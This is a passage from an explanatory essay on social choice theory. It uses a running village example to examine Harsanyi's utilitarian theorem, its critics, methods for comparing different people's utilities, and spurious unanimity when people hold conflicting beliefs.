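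The group can stick to its plan by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. Each day, the group multiplies every weight by that person's discount factor, so after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the group goes to work as planned.

This keeps the group consistent, but after ten days Dora's weight is less than a three-hundredth of Ben's. She might not object on the first day, because she cares so little about the tenth, but she probably will once the tenth day comes. The problem is worse between generations, since a perfectly consistent group would keep serving the preferences of the people who made the first plan. Pitis suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade, though this makes the group somewhat less consistent. A sum with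 fixed weights is therefore safest for a single decision, like the village's, or for people who discount the future at the same rate.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Sen disagreed, calling the result "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities in the theorem are whatever numbers make a person's choices between lotteries fit expected utility. Utilitarians want to add up how well off people are, and Sen saw no reason to assume that these numbers measure that.

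Suppose we could measure Ana's and Ben's welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. Both are cautious, and consider a guaranteed 25 as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. Their utilities might then be the square roots of their welfare, since the square root of 25 is 5, which is halfway between 0 and 10, the square roots of 0 and 100. One plan would give Ana 100 and Ben 0, and another would give each of them 36.

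| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for Ana | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare prefers the first plan, while Harsanyi's sum with equal weights favours the second.

The economist John Weymark added that the sum partly reflects how we choose to write the numbers down. We could replace each utility in the village's original table with 2 raised to the power of that utility, and then multiply Ana's number by Ben's. The clinic would score 1,024, the road 512 and the park 4,096, which is the same order the sums gave. If a product gives the same ranking, it is hard to see why the sum should have any special moral importance.

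Greaves replies that Sen's objection assumes there was already a precise scale of welfare that Harsanyi's could fail to match. She gives the analogy of asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. We can all tell which is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. In her view, early utilitarians' talk of welfare was similarly vague. Harsanyi proposed a way to make it precise and showed that, on that reading, a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his assumptions.

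Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without assuming that welfare is vague. They imagine an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, and who can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, given enough variety in people's circumstances, each person's welfare must match their utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

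Suppose a coin toss gives either Ana or Ben a welfare of 100 and the other 0. Both are cautious, and each finds the toss exactly as good as a certain 25 for both, so by Pareto indifference the observer must be indifferent too. But total welfare is 100 however the coin lands and only 50 under the certain option, so an observer who adds up welfare must prefer the toss. So an observer who accepts Harsanyi's conditions can't measure welfare on the original scale.

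This is a good argument against utilitarians who accept those conditions. Someone who believes in an independent scale of welfare will more likely reject Pareto indifference and say that Ana and Ben are too cautious about their own welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that the conditions can themselves be challenged. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it rescues Harsanyi's interpretation.

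A goal-based theory is less exposed to Sen's objection than a theory of welfare, because it starts from people's rankings and doesn't depend on utility measuring how well off they are. But it still needs a reason why people's attitudes to risk should affect what the village builds. If Ben became bolder, his utilities for middling outcomes would fall relative to those for his best and worst, even if he still wanted the same things in the same order. The best answer seems to be that the risks someone will take for a goal are good evidence of how much they want it, though this is less convincing for people who simply hate gambling.

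### The separateness of persons

In another argument for adding utilities, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society and would then have that person's goals. This observer would treat a conflict between two people as a gamble faced by one person. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are comparable, the observer would value the clinic at half of 10, the road at half of 9 and the park at half of 12, and would choose the park.

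John Rawls thought this was the basic mistake of utilitarianism. One person may sensibly put up with a visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but Ben's walk does nothing to make up for what happens to Ana's child. Rawls accused utilitarians of extending the way one person chooses to a whole society, and so failing to "take seriously the distinction between persons".

Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that many arguments for utilitarianism don't treat society as one big person. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is a partial exception because, although it keeps Ana's and Ben's rankings separate, it requires the group's ranking to meet conditions devised for a single rational person. Diamond's coin toss shows a problem with this requirement.

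One version of Rawls's objection is that the person who loses gets no compensation. Chappell and Meissner answer that this would also rule out taxing the rich to help the poor. The fact that people are distinct doesn't mean each may veto any policy that makes them worse off. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks losses always need compensating. Ana could still say that taking some of a rich person's money is different from leaving a child without care.

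Another version of the objection is that a sum treats people as interchangeable containers of welfare. Chappell and Meissner imagine a woman who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people and feels no more torn than if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that something is wrong with her, but deny that utilitarians must be like her. An art lover might use one painting to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and still mourn the painting. Likewise, Ana's welfare and Ben's can be separate goods, each worth wanting for its own sake, even if we sometimes have to trade one for the other.

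This shows that adding is compatible with caring about individuals. It makes little practical difference to Ana, though, because the villagers would regret what happens to her child but still build the park.

The remaining version denies that small benefits to many people can ever outweigh a great harm to one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker, Jones, in severe pain in the transmitter room of a television station. We can save him from an hour of pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most of us would help Jones however many people were watching.

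Derek Parfit explained the case by saying that Jones has priority because he is much worse off than the viewers, which is compatible with adding up benefits if we give extra weight to the worse off. Parfit also argued against the claim that it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. A year has about half a million minutes. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each person. Everyone gains one year if the community always chooses the year, but about two years if it always chooses the minutes.

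That argument is powerful when the choices repeat and everyone shares in the gains. In a single choice, one person loses a year and nobody compensates them, which is what worried Rawls. Chappell and Meissner respond that the expected value of a choice doesn't depend on how often we make it, so the minutes must be better in a single case too. But this assumes that we can measure the combined value of those minutes, which someone who rejects adding won't accept.

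### From a ranking to a prescription

Even if the village accepts the sum and ranks the park above the clinic and the road, it doesn't follow that the village ought to build the park. Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into a theory of individual welfare, a method of adding welfare up, and the claim that we ought to bring about the best outcome we can. Harsanyi's theorem concerns only the method of adding, so it doesn't establish what the village ought to do.

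A choice rule selects an option directly from people's utilities. Maximising their sum is one of several such rules. Another, associated with Rawls, is to choose the option that is best for the worst-off person. With the village's original numbers, that option is the road, because its lower score is 3, while the clinic and the park each leave someone with 0.

*A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) shows that both rules always select something, treat everyone alike, respect unanimous favourites and don't change abruptly when utilities change slightly. They differ in a single condition about uncertainty. Suppose we would choose the same option whether it rains or shines. Both versions of the condition say we must also choose it when we don't know the weather. In the version that leads to the sum, we know only the chance of rain and judge each option by everyone's expected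 utilities. In the version that leads to the worst-off rule, we judge each option by the lower of the two utilities it might give each person.

For example, suppose a road is worth 3 to each of two neighbours, while a park is worth 12 to whichever of them lives beside it and 0 to the other. A coin toss will decide where the park goes. After the toss, the worst-off rule picks the road, wherever the park would go. Before the toss, the park has an expected utility of 6 for each neighbour, so the same rule applied to expected utilities picks the park. Maximising the sum picks the park both before and after the toss. But if the neighbours judge each option by its worst possible outcome for them, the park is worth 0 to each before the toss. Maximising the sum then picks the road before the toss and the park after it, while the worst-off rule picks the road both times. Which rule looks consistent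 therefore depends on how we think people should deal with uncertainty.

Other rules use the sum without maximising it. The village could choose any project that scores at least 9, or build the highest-scoring project that doesn't require taking anyone's land without consent. Both rules can use the same ranking of outcomes, because they limit what the village must or may do with it.

A supporter of maximising can ask why anyone should choose a lower-ranked project. If the reason is something people want for its own sake, such as keeping their land, the ranking should already include it. If nobody wants it, a theory based on people's goals has no obvious place for it. This argument is good when applied to a council that acts on behalf of the whole village and has no goals of its own. It is much weaker when applied to Ben, who could perhaps raise the total by spending every weekend driving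 Ana's child to the distant hospital. Even if everyone agreed that this would be the better outcome, Ben could still ask why he isn't allowed to keep some of his weekends.

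## How are different people's goals weighed against each other?

Anyone who adds up the village's utilities has to decide how much a point for Ana counts relative to a point for Ben. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine this, because it allows any weights, and neither do the clerk's numbers.

Utility, like temperature, can be measured on scales with different zeros and units. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but the hotter of two days is the same on either scale. Ana's utilities are 10 for the clinic, 6 for the road and 0 for the park. This means that she likes the clinic best and the park least, and that the road is as good for her as a 0.6 chance of the clinic and a 0.4 chance of the park. The clerk could record the same facts as 100, 60 and 0, or as 25, 17 and 5.

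Moving the zero doesn't change the winner, because it adds the same amount to every project's total. Changing the size of a point can change the winner, even though nobody's ranking of the projects changes. If the clerk writes 100, 60 and 0 for Ana and leaves Ben's numbers alone, the clinic beats the park by 100 to 12. If the clerk multiplies only Ben's numbers by 10, the park beats the clinic by 120 to 10. Scoring both people from 0 to 1 produces the tie we saw earlier.

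In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) trace the difficulty of comparing people's well-being to the fact that each person's preferences form a separate ranking, with no obvious link to anyone else's. But they think it would be implausible to deny that we can ever make such comparisons. For example, when Donald gives $5 to buy a child a mosquito net, he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. A goal-based theory has to explain what makes a comparison like this correct.

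### Giving everyone the same range

One solution is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, which economists call relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The method needs only a list of options and each person's ranking of lotteries, so it doesn't require direct access to anyone's mind.

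*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) reaches the same rule by measuring the strength of a preference in probabilities. Suppose one plan is as good for Ana as a 0.7 chance of her best option, with her worst option otherwise, and a second plan is as good as a 0.4 chance. Her preference for the first plan then has a strength of 0.3. If Ben prefers the second plan equally strongly and everyone else is indifferent, Karni and Weymark require the group to be indifferent too. Adding this condition to Harsanyi's gives everyone equal weight on the scale from 0 to 1.

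They acknowledge that the rule makes an ethical assumption by treating people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. In this they follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought such a postulate rests on ethical principle, not scientific proof. They also admit that their reasons for measuring strength this way are contentious.

The rule can go badly wrong if the list of options is short. Suppose Frank slightly prefers the park to the clinic and the road, but wouldn't give up a free lunch to get it. On a scale that covers only the three projects, the park gets 1 from Frank, just as the clinic gets 1 from Ana. With only two projects, each person gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote. If the village compares the projects two at a time, we get the same circle we found among Ana, Dora and Edith. *Statistical normalization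 methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that the same problem affects a family of methods, including this one, if we rescale people's utilities separately for each set of options.

A longer list of outcomes helps. If Frank's scale runs from the worst thing that could ever happen to him to the best, the choice between a park and a clinic takes up almost none of it. But then the clerk has to know where the clinic falls among everything that could happen to Ana. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and we saw that adding a botanical garden was enough to make the clinic beat the park. Peitler and Schlag warn that under a related method, a planner who could handpick the relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision.

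There are also other ways to treat people alike besides giving their utilities equal ranges. Sen pointed out that we could set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. These methods give different results for the village's three projects.

| | Clinic | Road | Park |
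|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Equal sums | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Equal variance | 2.43 | 2.05 | 2.35 |

The differences come from the road, which Ana likes fairly well and Ben doesn't. Equal sums weaken Ana's support for the clinic, because the points she gives the road, her second choice, can't also go to the clinic. Equal variance shrinks Ben's scale slightly more than Ana's, because his utilities are a little more spread out.

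Sen took this variety to show that the choice of equal ranges is arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively argues for equal variance, on the grounds that each party should have an equal say. It deals mainly with how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against one another, a problem with the same mathematical form as weighing different people's goals. An equal say is an attractive aim when people vote, but less so when we want to know who stands to lose more, since a person with a great deal at stake should perhaps have a greater say.

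The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equal ranges follow from what utility measures, not from a concern for fairness. If utility measures only how far the world matches someone's preferences, then two people who each have their worst option have equally low utility. Hausman thought the resulting comparisons were unfair and concluded that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for this zero-one rule fail. Weintraub also argues that if unacceptable comparisons did refute a theory of well-being, they would refute other plausible theories too.

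Hausman's argument is hard to reject if "how far" means only a position in a ranking. But we seem to mean more than that when we ask whether Ana's loss is greater than Ben's. Frank, for example, could end up with the project he ranks last and hardly notice.

### How strongly people feel

We could try to measure directly how strongly people want things. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using just-noticeable increments of pleasure as the unit. Karni and Weymark cite later work that turns this idea into a weighted form of utilitarianism. To apply the method to desires, the clerk would count the smallest differences in strength that each person can detect. Suppose Ana can detect twenty steps between not caring about something and wanting it as much as she wants care for her child, while Ben can detect eight between not caring and wanting his walk. Ana's goal would then count for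 more.

The method assumes that every step matters equally, whoever notices it. But people may differ in how finely they notice their own feelings. Someone who has kept a diary of their moods for years might detect twenty steps where Ben detects eight, without wanting anything more strongly than he does. We can't check this by comparing one person's feelings directly with another's.

Asking people to rate their desires out of 10 is easy, but one person's 10 may be another's 6, and anyone who knows what the ratings are for has a reason to exaggerate. A brain scan would prevent the exaggeration, but we would still have to know that the same activity in two brains meant the same strength of desire, which is what we were trying to find out.

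Some of our most important goals produce little feeling. Most people rarely feel a strong desire to go on breathing, yet they would give up almost anything to do so. A man may calmly sign a will leaving his house to his niece, then be furious about a parking space an hour later. If we weighed goals only by feeling, the parking space might count for more than the house. Strong feelings are still useful evidence of how much a goal matters, especially when they last and match what the person would give up for it.

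### Being Ana or being Ben

Harsanyi, like Arrow, suggested comparing people using extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Someone with extended preferences can rank eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, against eating fish as Laurence, with his.

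If someone can rank lotteries over such lives, we can measure the gains to different people in a common unit. Suppose Edith assigns a value of 10 to being Ana with care for her child and 0 to being Ana without it. She considers being Ben without his walk as good as an even chance of those two lives, so it is worth 5. She considers being Ben with his walk as good as a 0.9 chance of being Ana with care and a 0.1 chance of being Ana without it, so it is worth 9. On Edith's scale, Ana gains 10 from the clinic and Ben gains 4 from the park, so the village should build the clinic.

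Greaves and Lederman think it makes sense to ask this of Edith, even though she can't become Ana or Ben. It is normal English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. We can also prefer things we can't bring about, as when someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be well.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, sees two flaws in Harsanyi's version, which asks Edith to imagine being Ana. Edith may be unable to have some of Ana's characteristics without ceasing to be Edith. She may also have reasons for her preference that are unrelated to who is better off. For example, she might rather be an honest pauper than a happy swindler because she disapproves of swindling. Adler proposes replacing this empathy with sympathy, so that Edith cares about Ana and asks what she would want for Ana's sake.

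Sympathy avoids the puzzle about identity, but it also relies on Edith's judgements of what makes a life go well, and a goal-based theory was meant to need only people's goals. If Edith thinks that care for a child is more important than a walk, she may be right, but she is no longer just reporting how much Ana and Ben want things.

The method must also handle disagreement between Edith and other observers. Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if we described the lives fully enough. Broome (1993) offers himself as a counterexample in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. He would rather live as an academic, with an academic's character and pay, than as a financial adviser, with an adviser's character and pay, because an academic has a small chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows he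 would value knowledge less if he were an adviser, but he does value it now.

Harsanyi's argument for agreement starts from the fact that people's preferences have causes. If we knew all the causes, we could write a single formula that predicted anyone's preferences from their upbringing, biology and so on. Broome accepts that the formula would be the same for everyone but denies that this gives everyone the same preferences. The formula would predict one ranking for people with an academic's history and another for people with an adviser's.

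Broome explains the mistake with a simpler case. Suppose people come to care more about comfort and less about excitement as they age. We could write a formula for someone's utility that includes their age, and their utility might rise as they got older. This wouldn't show that they liked getting older, because age is in the formula only as a cause of what they prefer. An equally good formula could make utility fall with age.

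If observers disagree, we have to combine their rankings of lives before we can combine the villagers' rankings of projects. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend looking for rules that violate Arrow's independence condition.

In their 2016 paper, Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are not a promising basis for comparing people. Depending on the details, the method may contradict people's preferences about their own lives, leave a vast number of comparisons unsettled, or tie preferences to well-being in a way Greaves and Lederman find deeply unattractive. The first two problems can arise in the village. If the clerk always follows Edith's ranking, she may rank one of Ben's possible lives above another that Ben prefers. If the clerk accepts only comparisons that every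 observer shares, very few may be left. Even so, if the baker, the shopkeeper and the doctor would all rather be Ben without his walk than Ana without care, that is some evidence about who has more to lose.

### Measuring in money

Weighing people's goals against each other would be easier if we could measure them all in a common external unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) count people's utilities as comparable if they share such a unit. The unit can be an ordinary good or something more abstract, but each extra unit must raise everyone's utility by the same amount, whatever they already have.

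Suppose a day's holiday and a jar of honey both meet this requirement for Ana and Ben. We ask each of them how much of each good they would value as much as the project they want.

| | Days of holiday | Jars of honey |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, to Ana | 20 | 30 |
| The park, to Ben | 15 | 40 |

Ana's goal is larger than Ben's when measured in holidays, but smaller when measured in honey. Each column uses the same unit for both people, but the two results may differ simply because Ana likes honey more than Ben does, or likes holidays less. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their units reflect what people actually feel, and say that choosing between units takes further economic or ethical considerations. They show that for people whose rankings fit expected utility, Harsanyi's sum and relative utilitarianism differ only in which unit they use.

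Economists most often use money to compare people's goals. In a cost-benefit analysis, the value of a project to someone is the most they would pay for it. Suppose Ana could pay at most £300 for the clinic, while Ben, who is rich, would pay £2,000 for the park. The analysis would strongly favour the park. If they swapped incomes, Ana might pay £5,000 for the clinic and Ben £100 for the park, even though Ana would care about her child, and Ben about his walk, as much as before.

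Willingness to pay favours the rich because a pound has worth only through the ends it serves. Ana's last £300 pays for food and heating, while Ben would otherwise spend his £2,000 on a second holiday. When Ana offers her £300, she gives up far more important things per pound than Ben does, but the analysis counts their pounds equally.

Some economists tried to avoid comparing people by asking only whether the winners could compensate the losers. If Ana would accept £500 in place of the clinic, Ben could pay her and still be glad to have the park. If he really pays, both of them prefer the result and nobody has to compare their gains. But the project passes the test if he could pay, even if he keeps the money and Ana's child goes without care. Greaves and Lederman say this approach still compares people, because it makes the highly implausible assumption that an extra dollar does everyone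 the same amount of good, however rich they are. The result also depends on whether we ask what Ana would pay to keep the clinic or what she would accept to give it up. She can't pay more than she has, but she might refuse any sum to give up her child's care.

A more refined method converts each person's situation into the amount of money they would need, at a fixed set of prices, to be equally well off. The economist Paul Samuelson called adding up these amounts a "perversion". Caradonna and Raines give an example of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue, where one reform has the higher sum of these amounts and the other has the higher sum of utilities that are comparable between people.

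We could correct for wealth by giving more weight to a poor person's pound. If an extra pound does Ana ten times as much good as it does Ben, her £300 counts as £3,000 and the clinic wins. This is much better than treating every pound alike, and it is often practical, because governments know people's incomes but not their utilities. But the figure of ten already compares how much good a pound does Ana and Ben, so we can't use money to justify it.

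### Primary goods

John Rawls also proposed comparing means, but without measuring utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he listed primary goods, his term for things a rational person wants whatever else they want. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that allow people to respect themselves. For example, someone who hopes to write a book and someone who hopes to start a church both need freedom of speech and an income.

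A clerk who followed Rawls would compare people's shares of primary goods, instead of asking whether Ana's goal is larger than Ben's, and would give most attention to whoever had least. Anyone can find out that Ana has a low income and poor opportunities without measuring her feelings or imagining being her. But the clerk would still need a way to weigh the goods against one another to decide who has less overall when, for example, Edith has more money and Dora has more opportunities.

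Sen objected in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) that people differ in what they can do with the same means. Suppose Grace and Dora both need treatment at the distant hospital, and each gets £500 for the journeys. Dora can take the bus, so the money raises her chance of completing the treatment by 0.6. Grace uses a wheelchair and needs an expensive adapted taxi, so the money raises her chance by only 0.1. If the treatment is worth 10 to each of them on some common scale, the £500 is worth 6 to Dora and 1 to Grace. Sen concluded that we should compare what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

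Rawls replied that he had designed the list for people whose needs fall within a normal range. A society could deal with illness and disability later, when it makes particular laws and knows how common various needs are and what it costs to meet them. He also thought citizens share responsibility for their own goals, so someone who can't be happy without expensive wine has no claim to a larger income than someone content with beer.

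This is a reasonable defence of primary goods as a standard of justice, because Rawls never meant them to measure how far people fulfil their goals. But it doesn't help much in deciding how much extra Grace should get for travel, because the village has to consider what the money is for and how far it gets her, which means looking at ends again. And if we ought to fulfil people's goals, we can't ignore the wine drinker's disappointment, though we can take into account that tastes may change and that the same money might fulfil more goals elsewhere.

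The worth of a means depends on how much it raises the chance of an end and on how much that end is worth. A common means can therefore measure people's goals only if both are the same for everyone. Sen's objection concerns the chances. But even if Grace got enough money to match Dora's chance, her money would be worth as much as Dora's only if Grace's treatment mattered as much to Grace as Dora's did to Dora. Primary goods were supposed to make that comparison between ends unnecessary.

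### When only some comparisons are possible

None of these methods gives an exact exchange rate between Ana's points and Ben's, but the village may not need one. Sen used the example of Nero, who according to legend let Rome burn. We can be confident that Nero's enjoyment was smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans, even if we don't know exactly how to compare him with any of them.

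In the village, the whole ranking depends on how many of Ben's points one of Ana's is worth.

| Ben's points to one of Ana's | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.75 | Park | Road | Clinic |
| 0.75 to 1.2 | Park | Clinic | Road |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | Clinic | Park | Road |
| More than 1.5 | Clinic | Road | Park |

The road never comes first, so the village can reject it without comparing Ana and Ben. Both would do better with a lottery that builds the clinic with probability 0.7 and the park with probability 0.3. The lottery is worth 7 to Ana and 3.6 to Ben, while the road is worth 6 to Ana and 3 to Ben.

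The choice between the clinic and the park depends on whether the rate is above 1.2, that is, on whether the care matters more to Ana than the walk matters to Ben. We might be sure that the rate is above 1.2 even if we had no idea whether it was 2 or 20. If Ana would give up nearly everything she has for the care, Ben would give up very little for the walk, and almost everyone would rather be in his position than hers, we have evidence that the clinic is the better choice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each part has the weaknesses we have seen, but those weaknesses are different, so it would be surprising if all the parts were wrong in the same direction.

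In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, Pivato (2011) develops a general theory of this kind. He assumes that we can tell which of two changes in people's lives is the bigger improvement in some cases but not all. One policy counts as at least as good as another if it brings at least as large a total gain under every set of utilities that fits those judgements. For example, if we can pair each person who loses with a different person who clearly gains more, the total goes up under every such set. If different sets rank two policies differently, the theory leaves the policies unranked.

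Leaving two options unranked is different from calling them equally good. Suppose the village knows only that one of Ana's points is worth between 1 and 2 of Ben's. The clinic is then worth between 10 and 20 of Ben's points, and the park is worth 12. If the two were equally good, adding a bench that raised the park's value from 12 to 12.5 would make the park better than the clinic. But 12.5 is still between 10 and 20, so the village still can't rank the two without learning more about Ana and Ben.

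## What if people agree on a means for conflicting reasons?

If everyone in the village preferred the same project, the Pareto principle would require the group to prefer it too, whatever weight each person had, so the village wouldn't need to compare Ana's points with Ben's. But people rank projects partly by what they expect them to do, and sometimes they agree on a project only because they disagree about its effects.

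Suppose the village could build a second road, along the river. Edith wants it because she expects it to bring traffic past her shop, and Ben because he expects it to draw traffic away and leave the lanes quiet for walking. Both would vote for the road, but traffic in the village can't both rise and fall, so at least one of them is wrong.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity because the two share a preference but not the reasons for it. Mongin argues that only the reasons behind a preference can give an outside observer a reason to favour an option. Here those reasons conflict, so the observer may reject the road but does not have to.

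*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which some voters want to pass an amendment and others want to block it. Each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it, so both support a two-thirds rule, although at most one of these beliefs can be true.

### A duel that both men want

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each man values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and not fighting at 0. Either can back out, but each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, the duel's expected value to each man is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, so both prefer to fight.

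Now suppose they agreed that the first man had a chance *p* of winning. He would expect 6*p* − 5 and his opponent 1 − 6*p*, which add up to −4 whatever *p* is.

| First man's chance of winning | First man expects | Second man expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 according to him, 0.15 according to his opponent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both say 0.85 | 0.1 | −4.1 | −4 |
| Both say 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
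| Both say 0.15 | −4.1 | 0.1 | −4 |

The totals assume that a point is the same size for both men, but the problem exists even without that assumption. The first man wants to fight only if he has more than a five in six chance of winning, and the second only if the first man's chance is below one in six, so no shared belief about that chance could make them both willing.

Mongin constructs such a case from just two people who disagree about which of two outcomes is better and which of two events is more likely. Suppose the village chooses its project based on the weather on 1 May. Under plan A it builds the clinic if it rains and the park if it stays dry, and under plan B it does the reverse. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, so plan A is worth 7 to her and plan B 3. Ben thinks it is 0.3, so plan A is worth 8.4 to him and plan B 3.6. Both prefer plan A. But if the chance of rain is really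 0.5, each plan is worth 5 to Ana and 6 to Ben, and the village has no reason to choose one over the other.

### Where Harsanyi's argument breaks

Harsanyi's theorem can fail when people disagree about probabilities, and a bet that matters to only one person shows why.

Suppose Ana would receive something worth 10 to her if it rains on 1 May. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, so she is indifferent between this bet and something worth 7 for certain. Nobody else cares which she gets, so by Pareto indifference the group must be indifferent too. If the group gives Ana any weight, it must therefore also believe that the chance of rain is 0.7. But Ben thinks the chance is 0.3, and a similar bet for him would require the group to believe that. The group can't believe both, so it has to give Ana or Ben a weight of zero.

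Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved an early result of this kind. In their model, the group forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. It also adopts any belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option if, in the members' own judgment, another would be better for some of them and worse for none. Only a dictatorial rule for combining beliefs can meet all these conditions.

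Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, requires the group's ranking to fit expected utility, as its members' rankings do, and to satisfy the Pareto principle. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, the weaker form of the principle makes one person's beliefs or values decisive for the group, and the stronger form makes such a ranking impossible.

The group might try to avoid this problem by leaving some options unranked. Suppose people have ranges of probabilities in mind, and call one option at least as good as another only if that holds for every probability in their range. According to later papers, Danan and colleagues proved in 2016 that the group can then give everyone some weight if at least one belief falls within everyone's range. If Ana's range for rain is 0.5 to 0.8 and Ben's is 0.3 to 0.6, the group can use the overlap, 0.5 to 0.6.

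But people usually find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for this and for gaps and inconsistencies in the group's ranking. Even then, a group that follows the Pareto principle must ignore somebody unless there is a belief that everyone finds most plausible. If Ana's single best guess is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.51, the group must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

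### Which agreements should count?

Since the full Pareto principle is too strong, several economists have tried to limit it to agreements that aren't spurious. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its belief a weighted sum of their beliefs. The result about beliefs is surprising because their condition isn't about how to combine them.

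With equal weights, the group gives each duellist an even chance of winning, expects a total of −4 and prefers that they don't fight. Howard Raiffa had noticed the same conflict in 1968 while studying how to combine expert advice. All the experts may prefer one option even though another comes out ahead when their probabilities and utilities are each averaged, and Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

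In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a different test, in which an agreement counts if there is also some single belief under which everyone would prefer the option. They accept trades that depend on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but when beliefs conflict, somebody may be mistaken. The duel fails this test. It also fails Billot and Qu's stricter test, which requires that each person would still prefer the option if they had anyone else's beliefs.

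The two tests can give different answers in Mongin's example of a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. Others want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening their traditions. Suppose there is one person of each kind, and not building the bridge is worth 0 to both.

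| | Old way of life ends | Old way of life survives |
|---|---|---|
| Moderniser | 10 | 1 |
| Traditionalist | −20 | 1 |

If both believed that the old way of life would survive, both would gain 1, so their agreement passes the no-betting test. It fails the stricter test, because the traditionalist would oppose the bridge if they had the moderniser's beliefs. If the old way of life really has a one-half chance of ending, the expected total is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4. The stricter test seems better here, because the no-betting test shows only that the two could have agreed without either being mistaken, and one of them probably is seriously mistaken.

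In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study people who are too unsure to compare two options. They consider the modest-sounding principle that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians consider a reform whose results depend on world events. If events go one way, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second. If they go the other way, it is worth −70 to the first and 30 to the second. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Both politicians think the chance of the first outcome could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

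The first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and the second expects the same gain if it is 0.2. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and under the principle the group can't say so either. Yet the reform produces a total of −40 whatever happens. This agreement is as spurious as the duellists', although the two politicians have the same range of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the principle is compatible with giving weight to everyone's tastes only if they all share one precise belief.

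The principle works much better when limited to cases where everyone ranks the relevant outcomes the same way. Suppose both politicians would get 30 from the first outcome and −70 from the second, so the reform is worth trying only if the first has a chance of at least 0.7. One politician puts the chance between 0.6 and 0.8, the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither judges the reform to be at least as good as the status quo. A group that adopted the first politician's highest estimate, 0.8, would approve the reform, which would violate the restricted principle.

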